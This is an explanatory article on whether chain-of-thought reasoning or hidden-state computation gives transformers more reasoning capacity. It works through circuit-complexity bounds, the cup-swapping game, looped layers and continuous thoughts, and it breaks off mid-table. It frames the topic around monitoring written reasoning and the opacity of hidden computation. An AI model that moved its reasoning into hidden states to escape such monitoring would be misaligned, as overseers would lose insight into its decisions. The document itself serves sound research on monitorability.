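# Chain of thought versus computation in hidden states: which gives language models more reasoning capacity, and what their written reasoning reveals

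## How does reasoning in written steps differ from computing in hidden states?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text piece by piece, computing each piece from all the text before it. It can work on a problem in two ways. It can write out intermediate steps, which become part of the text it continues from. This is called chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning. It can also work inside the network, in long lists of numbers that are never turned into words, which researchers call latent reasoning, or hidden computation. Every model does some hidden computation, and most current models do a lot of both. Which way gives more capacity to reason matters outside computer science too, because developers now read the written steps to find out how a model reached its output, and hidden computation leaves them no text to read.

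### One forward pass

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. The software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 entries in one of the 2017 translation models). Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers learned in training; the basic 2017 model used 512 numbers per token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which replaces the vector at every position with a new one. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. The 2017 model had six layers in the half that generates text. The version of GPT-2 that *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) uses for comparison had 12, and models today have dozens.

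A layer has two stages. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. For position i it computes a weighted sum, Σ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a transformed copy of the state at position j and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to one. In "she sat on the river bank", attention can add information from "river" to the state at "bank". A mask sets the weights on all later positions to zero, so a state depends only on the text up to its own position. In the second stage, a small network transforms each position's vector separately.

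After the last layer, the model converts the state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run from input to that prediction is called a forward pass. The software picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The mask prevents the new token from changing the states at earlier positions, so the software stores those states and the new position reads from them.

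### Why the chain of steps runs out

A transformer computes the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ from the layer ℓ−1 states at positions up to i, so each step of hidden computation moves up one layer. For example, the state at position 500 in layer 10 can draw on the state at position 3 in layer 9, but not the one at position 3 in layer 11, even though the model has already computed it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build their theorems on a formal version of this layer-by-layer rule. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, picture the states as a grid in which hidden paths go only "up", to higher layers, or "right", to later positions.

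Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Counted in layers, a single pass through a 40-layer model has a serial depth of 40, however long the input is. An input of ten thousand tokens takes much more computation than a short one, but the model does the extra work in parallel, through the same 40 layers.

A sampled token gets around the limit. It comes out at the top, and on the next pass its vector goes in at the bottom, so a result that took 40 layers to reach is now available to layer 1. In an ordinary transformer there is no other route down, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out. Merrill and Sabharwal write this as a recursion. If f is the function from a text to its next token, and the dot stands for joining texts, then

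f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

Each round runs the whole network on text that includes the network's earlier output, so after 100 written tokens, the longest possible chain of computation in the 40-layer model is 101 × 40 = 4,040 layers.

That number is an upper limit, because not every token has to carry the result of a hard step. Layers are also a rough unit, because each contains many smaller operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted these operations instead, for four of Google's open Gemma 3 models. Their upper bounds on the depth of a single pass range from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest.

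A written token also carries much less information than the hidden state behind it. A choice among 37,000 tokens carries about 15 bits, while the state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Later positions can still read the rest of that state from the store, but only in layers above the one that computed it.

### 47 × 36, at once and in steps

Suppose a model has to answer 47 × 36 immediately. The schoolbook method starts with the units column, where 7 × 6 = 42, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 4. In the tens column, 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45, and adding the carry makes 49, so the next digit is 9 and the carry is again 4. In the hundreds column, 4 × 3 = 12, and adding the carry makes 16. The answer is 1,692.

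The four small products don't depend on one another, so a single layer could compute them all at different positions. The carries do form a chain, and the order of writing makes this awkward: if the model writes one digit at a time from the left, it has to begin with the 1, which comes from the last column in the chain. So the products and carries would all have to exist as hidden states, in the right order up the stack, before the first digit appears. For two-digit numbers that fits easily into dozens of layers. (Longer numbers need more carries, though there are methods with shorter chains than the schoolbook one, so multiplication alone does not prove that a single pass must fail.)

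Some networks do store products this way. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a small two-layer model that multiplies four-digit numbers without writing any steps. Its first layer computes products of digit pairs and stores them in the hidden states at earlier positions, and its second layer retrieves the ones needed for the current digit. Larger pretrained models may use a cruder method. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024), researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on two-digit multiplication. The models got better at identifying partial products, but teaching them partial products first did not help them multiply. The researchers concluded that the models were learning patterns in the symbols rather than calculating through the products.

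Now let the model write:

47 × 6 = 282
47 × 30 = 1410
282 + 1410 = 1692

Writing out the steps means that no single pass has to do much computation. While the model writes the first line, its hidden states have to hold 42, 24 and one carry. Once "282" is in the text, later passes no longer need those values. On the last line, attention retrieves the digits of 282 and 1410 from their positions in the text, and the two numbers happen to add without a carry.

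A model can write out the products without using them to reach its answer. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, had three small open models do two-digit multiplication in this format. They changed one written product by up to nine and checked whether the sum changed to match, then trained a detector on the hidden states to recognise the cases where it did. The detector classified Qwen3-8B as adding up its written products in about 66% of cases, Gemma2-9B in 60% and Llama-3.1-8B in 38%. In the remaining cases, the researchers think the model recalled the answer directly. Two-digit multiplication is easy enough for that to be possible, so these percentages are probably a poor guide to problems that a model can't solve without written steps.

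### Where chain of thought came from

Researchers first had models write out steps to get better answers, and later thought of reading the steps for safety. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before answering. In 2022, Wei and colleagues got similar behaviour from existing models without further training by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. They called this chain of thought, and it raised accuracy on many multi-step problems.

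From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. The model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Korbak and colleagues note that the reward mostly depends on the final answer, not the steps. Training therefore shapes the written reasoning indirectly, much as it shapes the hidden states. Prompted reasoning, by contrast, is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else the model writes.

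### Four forms of hidden computation

The simplest form of hidden-state computation is the **single pass**, in which the model must answer immediately, using only its ordinary stack of layers. Its accuracy under this condition is its no-CoT performance. Some training methods try to fit more reasoning into the pass, but they don't add layers.

**Filler tokens** are tokens without relevant content, such as a row of dots, placed before the answer. They give the model more positions for parallel computation and storage. The 40-layer model still has a chain of only 40 steps, because the tokens carry no results back to the bottom layer. For example, the small multiplication model in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) uses a format with a blank before each digit of the answer, and it holds the carry for that digit in the hidden state at the blank.

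With **continuous thoughts**, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, where a token would normally go. The best-known example is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024. As in written reasoning, the output of the top layer returns to the bottom of the stack, but the model passes back the whole vector instead of reducing it to one token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) calculate in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that 1,000 such steps would make the chain of hidden computation 1,000 times as long as in a single pass.

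**Looped layers** increase the number of sequential steps within a forward pass. A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times before it outputs a token, so four rounds through 40 layers give a depth of 160. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this can be a mild change, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as an ordinary model with 120, but the number of rounds can go much higher. In September 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses the technique. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this but said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

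*Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey, sorts methods by whether the extra computation happens along the sequence or up through the layers. That puts filler tokens and continuous thoughts in the same group. They should be separated when comparing serial depth, because only continuous thoughts extend the chain of serial steps.

### Three meanings of "capacity"

People who disagree about which method gives a model more reasoning capacity often mean different things by "capacity". They may mean what a model could compute, what it can learn, or what it can do at a price someone would pay.

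Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems concern a model's expressivity, which is the set of problems that some setting of its weights solves, whether or not training would find that setting. If they prove that a transformer can't solve a certain kind of problem without written steps, no amount of training will change that. Training still matters when they prove that a transformer with written steps can solve it, because a real model may never learn to do so.

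Ordinary training can fail to teach a model a computation that its hidden states are able to perform, as Bai and colleagues found with multiplication. A model with two layers and four attention heads per layer can multiply four-digit numbers. But when the researchers trained this architecture only on questions and answers, it got less than 1% right, and so did a version with 12 layers. It learned the outer digits of the answer but not the middle ones. The successful model was first trained on examples that included the products and running sums. The researchers then removed these steps from the left, a few more in each round, until only the question and answer remained, and the model reached 100% accuracy. Training without any written steps also worked when an extra training signal made the model predict the running sum from its hidden states.

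Every written token takes a forward pass, and Chen and colleagues complain that words like "so" and "the" use up passes while adding little to the reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that the very long chains behind their strongest result are probably impractical to run on a large model. Looping also adds computation. Four rounds through 40 layers take roughly as much computation as 160 layers, though the model only has to store the weights of 40. Comparisons therefore depend a good deal on what the experimenter holds fixed. A model that writes 500 tokens before answering has run some 500 more passes than one that answers at once, and if it scores higher, the extra computation may explain part of the gain. Filler tokens partly control for this, because they add the same number of positions without any written reasoning.

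## What does writing out steps let a transformer compute that one pass cannot?

To find out what a transformer can compute, theorists usually compare it to a circuit, a network of simple gates that turns input bits into output bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which makes counting possible. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its serial depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

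Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for every input length n, and theorists study how fast their size and depth grow with n. In the class TC0, depth stays constant, size grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and a gate can read any number of inputs. Such circuits can multiply two n-digit numbers or find the median of n numbers. In NC1, each gate reads at most two inputs, but depth can grow with the logarithm of n, which is about 10 levels for an input of 1,000 bits and 20 for a million, up to a constant factor. The class P contains every yes-or-no problem that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. TC0 is contained in NC1, which is contained in P. Most researchers believe that NC1 and P both contain problems that TC0 does not, but no one has proved either.

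### A single pass stays within TC0

Before their paper on chain of thought, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and "log precision", meaning that each number in the network has at most a constant times log n bits for an input of n tokens.

One can translate the network into gates, layer by layer. The main operation in attention is a sum over positions, and majority gates can add n short numbers in a constant number of levels. The small network in the second half of a layer handles each position separately, which also takes constant depth. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of constant depth, and a 40-layer model becomes a stack of 40 such circuits, which gets wider but no deeper as the input grows.

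Log precision gives the network just enough bits to store a position's number or to take an average over all positions. If the number of bits stays fixed as the input grows, the limit is tighter. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) explains that the pass then falls within AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. AC0 circuits can't even compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

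These limits hold for every setting of the weights. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that any procedure that runs the model a constant number of times is still in TC0. The number of passes has to grow with the input to compute anything outside TC0.

### Five cups and a long list of swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with the letters A to E on them. Someone swaps two cups, then two more, and so on. The model reads the list of swaps and has to name the final order. With three swaps:

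Start: A B C D E

Swap places 1 and 2: B A C D E

Swap places 2 and 4: B D C A E

Swap places 1 and 5: E D C A B

A person who updates the order after each swap needs as many steps as there are swaps. A team could finish sooner by dividing the work. One member combines swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement of the five places, another does the same for swaps 3 and 4, and so on. The team then combines these rearrangements in pairs, repeating until only one is left. For 1,024 swaps, this takes ten rounds in total. Only 120 rearrangements exist, so combining two of them is a lookup in a fixed table with 120 × 120 entries. The depth therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, which puts the game in NC1.

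Reducing the depth to a constant is harder because the order of the swaps matters. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns A B C D E into B C A D E, while the same swaps in reverse order give C A B D E. By contrast, if someone turns a 60-position dial many times by different amounts, the order of the turns makes no difference. A circuit can therefore add up all the turns at once, so finding the dial's final position is in TC0.

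David Barrington proved in 1989 that the cup game is NC1-complete, which means that one can translate every problem in NC1 into a cup game. (In his version each move can be any rearrangement, but no rearrangement of five cups takes more than four swaps.) The translation represents "true" by a particular rearrangement and "false" by leaving the cups alone. To compute "a and b", one performs a's rearrangement, then b's, then undoes a's, then undoes b's. If either is false, the other's moves cancel out and the cups end up where they started. If both are true, the cups end up rearranged, because the order of the moves matters. With five cups, one can choose the rearrangements so that this result serves as "true" for the next gate, and so on through the circuit. With four or fewer, the cups always end up where they started after a few levels of gates. Each level makes the list of moves four times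 as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a list of polynomial length.

A constant-depth circuit for the cup game would therefore give constant-depth circuits for everything in NC1. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, every transformer that answers in one pass fails at the game once the list of swaps is long enough.

Other tasks contain this game, though it looks artificial. For example, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses the game's hardness to show that following a path through a graph is hard. The game can be drawn as a graph with five points for the starting places, another five for the places after the first swap, and so on, with each point connected to the one its cup moves to. Finding where cup A ends up then means following a path.

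With written steps, the model can simply write down the new order after every swap. The next pass needs only that line and the next swap in the list, so the thousandth step is no harder than the first. The awkward part is finding the right swap. Attention computes averages, so a position i that has counted k items holds the fraction k/i, while position j holds m/j, and the different denominators get in the way of comparing k with m. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with the normalisation that transformers already apply inside each layer, which (in simplified form) subtracts the mean from a vector and rescales it to length one. They define

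φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y).

Multiplying x and y by the same positive number doesn't change φ, so the denominator i cancels and φ(k/i, 1/i) = φ(k, 1). The inner product of φ(k, 1) and φ(m, 1) equals 1 only if k = m, so attention can pick out the item whose number matches exactly.

### Small transformers on the cup game

He and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the game that allows only the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. They left out the other 60 because, when all 120 are allowed, a circuit that can count can tell whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the final orders. In the reduced game, counting doesn't help. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no shallow circuit does noticeably better on long random lists than a random guess, which has an accuracy of 1/60, or 0.0167.

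A four-layer model trained to write the running result after every move was fully accurate at all lengths up to 128 moves. Replacing its written steps with filler, random tokens or a template reduced accuracy to between 0.015 and 0.019. Models that had to answer without writing tracked only the first part of the list, even though they were trained on the correct running result at every position. With two layers they tracked about 8 moves, with four about 30 and with eight about 110, however long the list was.

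The theory predicts this, but the same experiments also produced two failures that don't follow from the TC0 bound, and they show how easily a failure of training can look like a limit of the architecture. A shallow circuit can completely solve one of the other games, yet models without written steps reached an accuracy of only 1/4 on it at 128 moves. Models trained to write only every k-th result stayed at chance, even though writing every second result requires each pass to combine only two moves, and a four-layer network can handle about 30.

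### How much each budget of steps buys

How much a transformer gains depends on how fast the number of written steps grows with input length. The table combines results from Merrill and Sabharwal with a tighter bound that Li and colleagues proved for short chains in 2024.

| Written steps for an input of length n | Steps if n = 1,000 | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
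| About log n | 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | 1,000 | The cup game, and everything else a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Whether a path leads from one point of a directed graph to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems in P |

**Logarithmic chains** don't enlarge the class of problems a transformer can solve, even though ten extra passes make the longest chain of operations eleven times as long. This is because there are few possible short chains. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are only 1,024 chains of ten tokens. A wide circuit can check them all at once, testing whether the model would have written each token at that point, and keep the one chain that passes every test. With a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens, there are about n¹⁵ chains of length log n. That number is polynomial, so the computation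 stays within TC0, but nobody could build such a circuit for an input of 1,000 tokens. A short chain can therefore be very useful in practice even though it doesn't change the class.

Xu and Sato extend this to somewhat longer chains by dividing them into blocks of log n steps. A constant-depth threshold circuit can simulate each block, so a chain of (log n)² steps gives no more power than a threshold circuit of depth about log n.

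**Linear chains** are long enough for the cup game and, more generally, for simulating any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states (120 in the cup game). They also have limits, because an ordinary program can reproduce whatever a transformer does in n steps using about n² time and about n memory. So n steps can't be enough to check every kind of nested grammar unless programs can do that in about n² time, and the best known algorithms take longer.

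With **polynomial chains**, the match with P is exact. To get everything in P, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at a rate of one written token per machine step. The tokens record what the machine wrote and which way it moved, and attention looks up what a given cell last contained. The converse is simpler. One forward pass takes polynomial time on an ordinary computer, so a polynomial number of passes does as well, and no such chain can leave P. Their general result for t(n) steps includes

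TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

where the outer terms stand for the problems that a Turing machine can solve in that much time or memory. Among the problems that become solvable are systems of linear equations and drawing every conclusion from a set of rules of the form "if a and b, then c". A single pass can't solve these in general unless TC0 equals P, which would mean that every efficient program has a constant-depth shortcut.

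Li and colleagues described the gain in terms of circuits. As Xu and Sato restate their theorem, a transformer with T written steps can evaluate any circuit with T gates, if its weights may differ for each input length. It writes the value of one gate per step. Attention fetches the values the gate needs from earlier in the text, and the small network computes the result. The cost of a chain therefore depends on how many operations a calculation contains, even if many of them could run side by side. For 1,024 swaps, that means about 1,000 written steps for a job that takes ten rounds in parallel. (Looped layers and continuous thoughts can exploit those ten rounds.)

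Feng and colleagues worked out particular cases of this in 2023, before the general theorems. Merrill and Sabharwal credit them with showing that written steps let a transformer solve a modular arithmetic problem that it probably can't solve otherwise. Feng and colleagues also made a similar argument for dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones, using earlier entries to work out later ones. A transformer can write out such a table entry by entry in its chain of thought.

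### How short can the chain be?

The general lower bound on chain length for ordinary transformers is weak. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) points out that Li and colleagues' theorem implies any problem outside TC0 needs a chain that grows faster than log n. That bound is far below the n steps known to be enough for the cup game.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) closes most of that gap for a simplified model. In "unique hard attention", each head reads only the highest-scoring position, whereas a real head takes a weighted sum over many. This simplification makes it possible to prove lower bounds without assuming any conjecture.

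The argument is easiest to follow for parity. In this model, one can set a fraction of the input bits in advance so that they draw attention away from most of the others. Each hidden state and each written token then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, however long the input is. If the chain is much shorter than the input, setting a few more bits for each token determines the entire chain and the answer, while many input bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so that answer would be wrong for some inputs. The length of a correct chain must therefore be at least proportional to that of the input.

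The same method gives these results:

- **Multiplication:** The middle bit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers requires about N steps. The schoolbook method writes about N² steps for the full product, but Amiri and colleagues construct a chain with about N log N.
- **Median:** Finding the median of N numbers takes about N steps, and listing the lower half in order is enough.
- **Paths in a graph:** Deciding whether one point can be reached from another takes at least about E log V steps for a graph with E connections and V points, even if it contains no cycles.
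- **Finite automata:** A hard-attention transformer either needs no chain at all or needs one proportional to the input. The cup game is in the second group, so writing the order after every swap is already about as short as possible in this model.
- **Filler tokens:** With only dots in place of written steps, parity would take more dots than any polynomial in the input length, compared with about N meaningful tokens.

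Some of these problems, including parity, multiplication and the median, are in TC0, so the TC0 bound does not imply that a transformer must write steps to solve them. A transformer with ordinary attention can be constructed to compute parity in a single pass. Amiri and colleagues picked these problems because transformers in practice struggle to learn them without written steps. They chose the hard-attention model partly because real attention heads often focus on a few positions. In their parity experiments, on strings of up to 500 bits, models could skip some steps and still succeed, but only if they wrote at least about every third one. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini also wrote chains that grew at least in proportion to the input length.

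These results concern the worst case, so a shorter chain might still work on most inputs. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic kind of attention would allow much shorter chains that a model could also learn.

### What the theorems leave open

The claim that a single pass fails at the cup game depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. Widely used conjectures in this field sometimes turn out to be false. For decades, researchers derived hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis, which is roughly the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. The new algorithm beats the conjectured limit by a fairly small margin and has no direct bearing on TC0 and NC1. Recent progress also doesn't seem to have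 brought a proof that they differ much closer. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in November about another major result and judged that its methods can't separate the traditional classes.

If TC0 and NC1 were equal, the cup game would no longer be an example of what written steps add. But a single pass still could not find paths in graphs or solve linear equations unless TC0 also equaled larger classes. Written steps would add nothing in principle only if TC0 equaled P, which would be far more surprising.

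A bigger problem with applying the theorems to real models is that they are asymptotic. They show that a fixed network eventually fails as inputs get longer, but not at what length. Combining about a million swaps in pairs, round after round, takes 20 rounds. Even if each round took two layers, a 40-layer model could in principle do this in one pass, and a list that long would fill the entire input of many current models. So the TC0 bound may never matter for the cup game at practical lengths. It should matter at much shorter lengths for problems where nobody knows how to save rounds by working in parallel, since each layer can then advance the calculation by only a few steps.

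It is also hard to tell how much of this applies to the tasks people give to models. When He and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of four open models with filler on the competition problems in MATH-500, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The drop shows that these models relied on their written reasoning. But He and colleagues don't know how well the best shallow circuit would do on these problems, so a different model of the same depth might not need to write out its reasoning.

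The positive results prove only that suitable weights exist. The exact match with P also relies on a slightly idealised transformer, with attention that averages evenly over the positions it selects and a more flexible form of normalisation. The constructions also make no mistakes, whereas a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would get through 1,000 swaps without an error only about 37% of the time.

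Real models can do much worse than that. He and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B their game in words, as a series of rotations of an object, with a table of each rotation's effect in the prompt. With its full written reasoning, the model found the final orientation in 62% of cases after four rotations and in 29% after eight. Without written reasoning, or with filler in its place, none of the Qwen3 models they tested got above 3%. The small trained models showed that four rotations are well within what a few layers can compute. The theorems don't explain why Qwen3 needs to write for such a short problem, or why it so often gets the answer wrong even when it writes.

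## Can computation in hidden states match or exceed written steps in theory?

The simplest argument for hidden computation is bandwidth. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. A model that passes whole states from step to step would therefore seem to have a large advantage over one that passes tokens.

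Raw bits are a poor measure of what a network can use, though. Layers process a state through weighted sums, so two states that differ only in the last bit of one number nearly always lead to the same output. Text can also carry more information as it gets longer. 500 tokens carry about 8,300 bits, and the model can look back at any of them. Many steps also need to pass on very little information. In the cup game, for example, the current order is one of 120, which fits into 7 bits.

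A larger state also does not lengthen the chain of operations. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if its width, the count of numbers in each state, grows as a fixed power of the input length. They also trained ordinary transformers on the cup game with 60 rearrangements and recorded how many moves each model could track with at least 95% accuracy. For six-layer models, doubling the width added about seven moves. Adding about five layers helped much more, doubling the number of moves. By their fitted lines, a model of width 512 tracks about 23 moves with six layers and about 310 with 24.

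To compete with written steps, hidden computation therefore needs more depth, which it can get from looped layers or from continuous thoughts.

### Imitating a written chain with loops

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues proved that a looped transformer can reproduce any chain of m steps written by another model in m loops, provided that the writing model always picks its most probable token. The looped model gets m dummy tokens after its input. A counter in the hidden states tracks the current loop, and in each loop the model updates only one dummy position and resets the later ones. It computes the token the writing model would have written, and attention moves that token one position to the right, where it serves as input for the next loop. The looped model needs a few more layers and attention heads than the writing model, and a slightly wider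 state to hold the counter.

This is a very wasteful way to reason. With an input of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 500, each loop recomputes 1,500 positions and uses one. That comes to 750,000 position updates, compared with about 1,500 for a model that writes its steps. But it proves that loops are at least as powerful as the same number of deterministic written steps. They could be more powerful if the model also used the other positions.

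In theory, computation in hidden states can match or exceed written steps on the cup game. Saunshi and colleagues show that a single layer, looped about log n times, can combine n rearrangements in pairs over successive rounds. Small models also learned to use loops this way on a simpler task, adding as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing any steps. On 32 numbers, a model with 12 separate layers got 100% right, a single layer looped 12 times got 99.6%, and the same layer without looping got none right.

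Looping a model's layers adds depth but no extra room to store facts. Saunshi and colleagues saw this when they trained language models of up to a billion parameters. A model with 12 layers run twice scored 34.3% on math word problems, compared with 29.3% for a model with 24 separate layers. On questions that tested memorised facts, the looped model did worse, scoring 9.3% against 11.2%.

### Doubling the path length in every loop

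Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a looped transformer can find paths in a graph, which a single pass probably can't do. For every pair of points i and j, the model stores whether it has found a path from i to j. It starts with only the direct connections. In each loop it checks every triple of points, and if it has found a path from i to k and one from k to j, it records a path from i to j. The recorded paths can be up to 2 connections long after one loop, 4 after two and 8 after three, so ten loops are enough for a graph with 1,000 points. Ten written steps would also be logarithmic in the size of the graph, but a chain of thought that short stays within TC0.

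The construction uses n³ filler tokens to store the triples, which is a billion tokens for 1,000 points. That makes it impractical, but the result is about how few sequential steps the problem requires.

Transformers can track the cup game, or simulate any other finite automaton, without filler. Merrill and Sabharwal show how an ordinary transformer can do this for n moves with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers. By that formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 moves, 40 layers for 256 and 80 layers for about 260,000. Their trained models needed 4.8 layers per doubling, close to the 4 in the formula. For a 40-layer model, 256 moves is a more cautious estimate than the million it could handle if each round took only two layers.

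Merrill and Sabharwal generalised these results in a companion paper, *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025). They proved that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens and about (log n)ᵈ loops solves exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class that threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth about (log n)ᵈ can solve. Together, the classes for all values of d make up NC, the problems that a large number of processors can solve very quickly in parallel. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reaches the same upper limits from different assumptions about the transformer, so the limits don't seem to depend much on the details of the model.

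### Several paths in one continuous thought

Continuous thoughts can search a graph without a billion filler tokens. Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, C leads to E, and E leads to F. The task is to determine whether A leads to F or to another point, G. A model that writes one point at a time has to choose between B and C. If it chooses B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, constructed a two-layer transformer that follows both branches at once. Each point has its own vector, at right angles to all the others. A continuous thought is the sum of the vectors of all points reached so far, scaled to length one:

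tᶜ = (1/√|Vᶜ|) · Σ uᵥ, summed over every point v in Vᶜ.

Here Vᶜ is the set of points within c connections of the start, and uᵥ is the vector of point v. In the example, the successive thoughts contain A, then A to C, then A to E, and finally A to F.

The model produces each new thought in two layers. The first layer copies the two ends of each connection into a single position. In the second layer, attention compares the current thought with the start of every connection. If the thought contains that point, the inner product is positive, and attention adds the point at the other end. The small network that follows removes faint traces of other points and gives the remaining points equal weight. To answer, the model compares how strongly F and G are present in the last thought.

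If no point is more than D connections away, D continuous thoughts are enough. The best known method with written tokens takes about n² steps for n points, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a shorter written chain exists. Amiri and colleagues proved a lower bound for paths in a graph, which suggests that written search really is slower, though only with hard attention. The doubling method is faster than continuous thoughts. On a path of 1,000 points in a row, it takes ten loops, whereas continuous thoughts need 999 steps because they advance one connection at a time.

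The construction also uses only a small share of a state's raw bits. Each state has three sections, and each section needs one number for every token in the vocabulary. A state of 4,096 numbers could therefore track about 1,300 points with one yes-or-no fact each, which makes about 1,300 usable bits out of 65,536. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a trained model could pack the sections more tightly by letting them share space and using vectors that are only roughly at right angles.

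They then trained a two-layer model on graph puzzles whose solutions take three or four connections, where guessing gets 50%. With continuous thoughts, it got almost all of them right. The same architecture got about 75% with written steps, no better than without any steps, and a 12-layer model with written steps got 83%. The continuous thoughts were much closer to the vectors of reachable points than to those of unreachable ones, even though the training data contained only the correct path. So training can produce this kind of parallel search on its own.

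However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to written reasoning. A model trained only on correct paths gets no examples of trying a branch and turning back, so it has to guess correctly at the first fork. The next set of experiments shows that a written chain can instead list every branch.

### Evaluating a calculation by size or by depth

Xu and Sato compare the two ways of reasoning on computation graphs, which are diagrams of a calculation with one node for each operation. Take this expression:

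(2 + 1) × (4 + 3) + (5 + 1) × (2 + 2)

It has seven operations, so a model that writes one result per step takes seven steps, producing 3, 7, 6, 4, 21, 24 and 45. A looped model can compute the four small sums in its first loop, because none of them depends on another. It does both multiplications in the second loop and the last addition in the third. The number of written steps grows with the size of the graph (its number of operations), while the number of loops grows with its depth (the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before). If the whole graph is one such chain, size and depth are equal and looping saves no steps.

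Xu and Sato prove this for both looped transformers and continuous thoughts, but the hidden methods need a much larger model. In their construction, the model gathers the entire input into one hidden state. Its feed-forward network has a separate block of weights for every operation, so the number of weights grows with the number of operations. The network runs all the blocks in every loop, and flags in the state mark which results are ready. A model that writes out its steps can reuse the same weights for each addition because it does one at a time. Xu and Sato mention that spreading the work over several positions would allow a narrower state.

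They then show that with about (log n)ᵏ iterations, looped transformers and continuous thoughts solve exactly the problems in the complexity class TCᵏ, if the width can grow polynomially and the weights can differ for each input length. The same number of written steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹, by the earlier argument about blocks of log n steps. So if TCᵏ⁻¹ and TCᵏ are different classes, hidden computation can solve problems that the same number of written steps can't. For an input of a million tokens, this means comparing about 20 loops with 20 written steps when k = 1, and 400 with 400 when k = 2. Few people would limit a written chain to 20 tokens on an input that long. The theorem is best read as a result about speed, since a model that may write more tokens can solve the same problems.

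Xu and Sato trained transformers with one or two layers on four problems to see whether small models follow this pattern. Their version of the cup game has 120 possible orders. In the graph task, the model decides whether two points are connected. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Problem size (loops / written) | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 64 written steps |
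|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup game | 64 / 64 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Connected points | 32 / 32 | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 32 / 16 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 82.5 |
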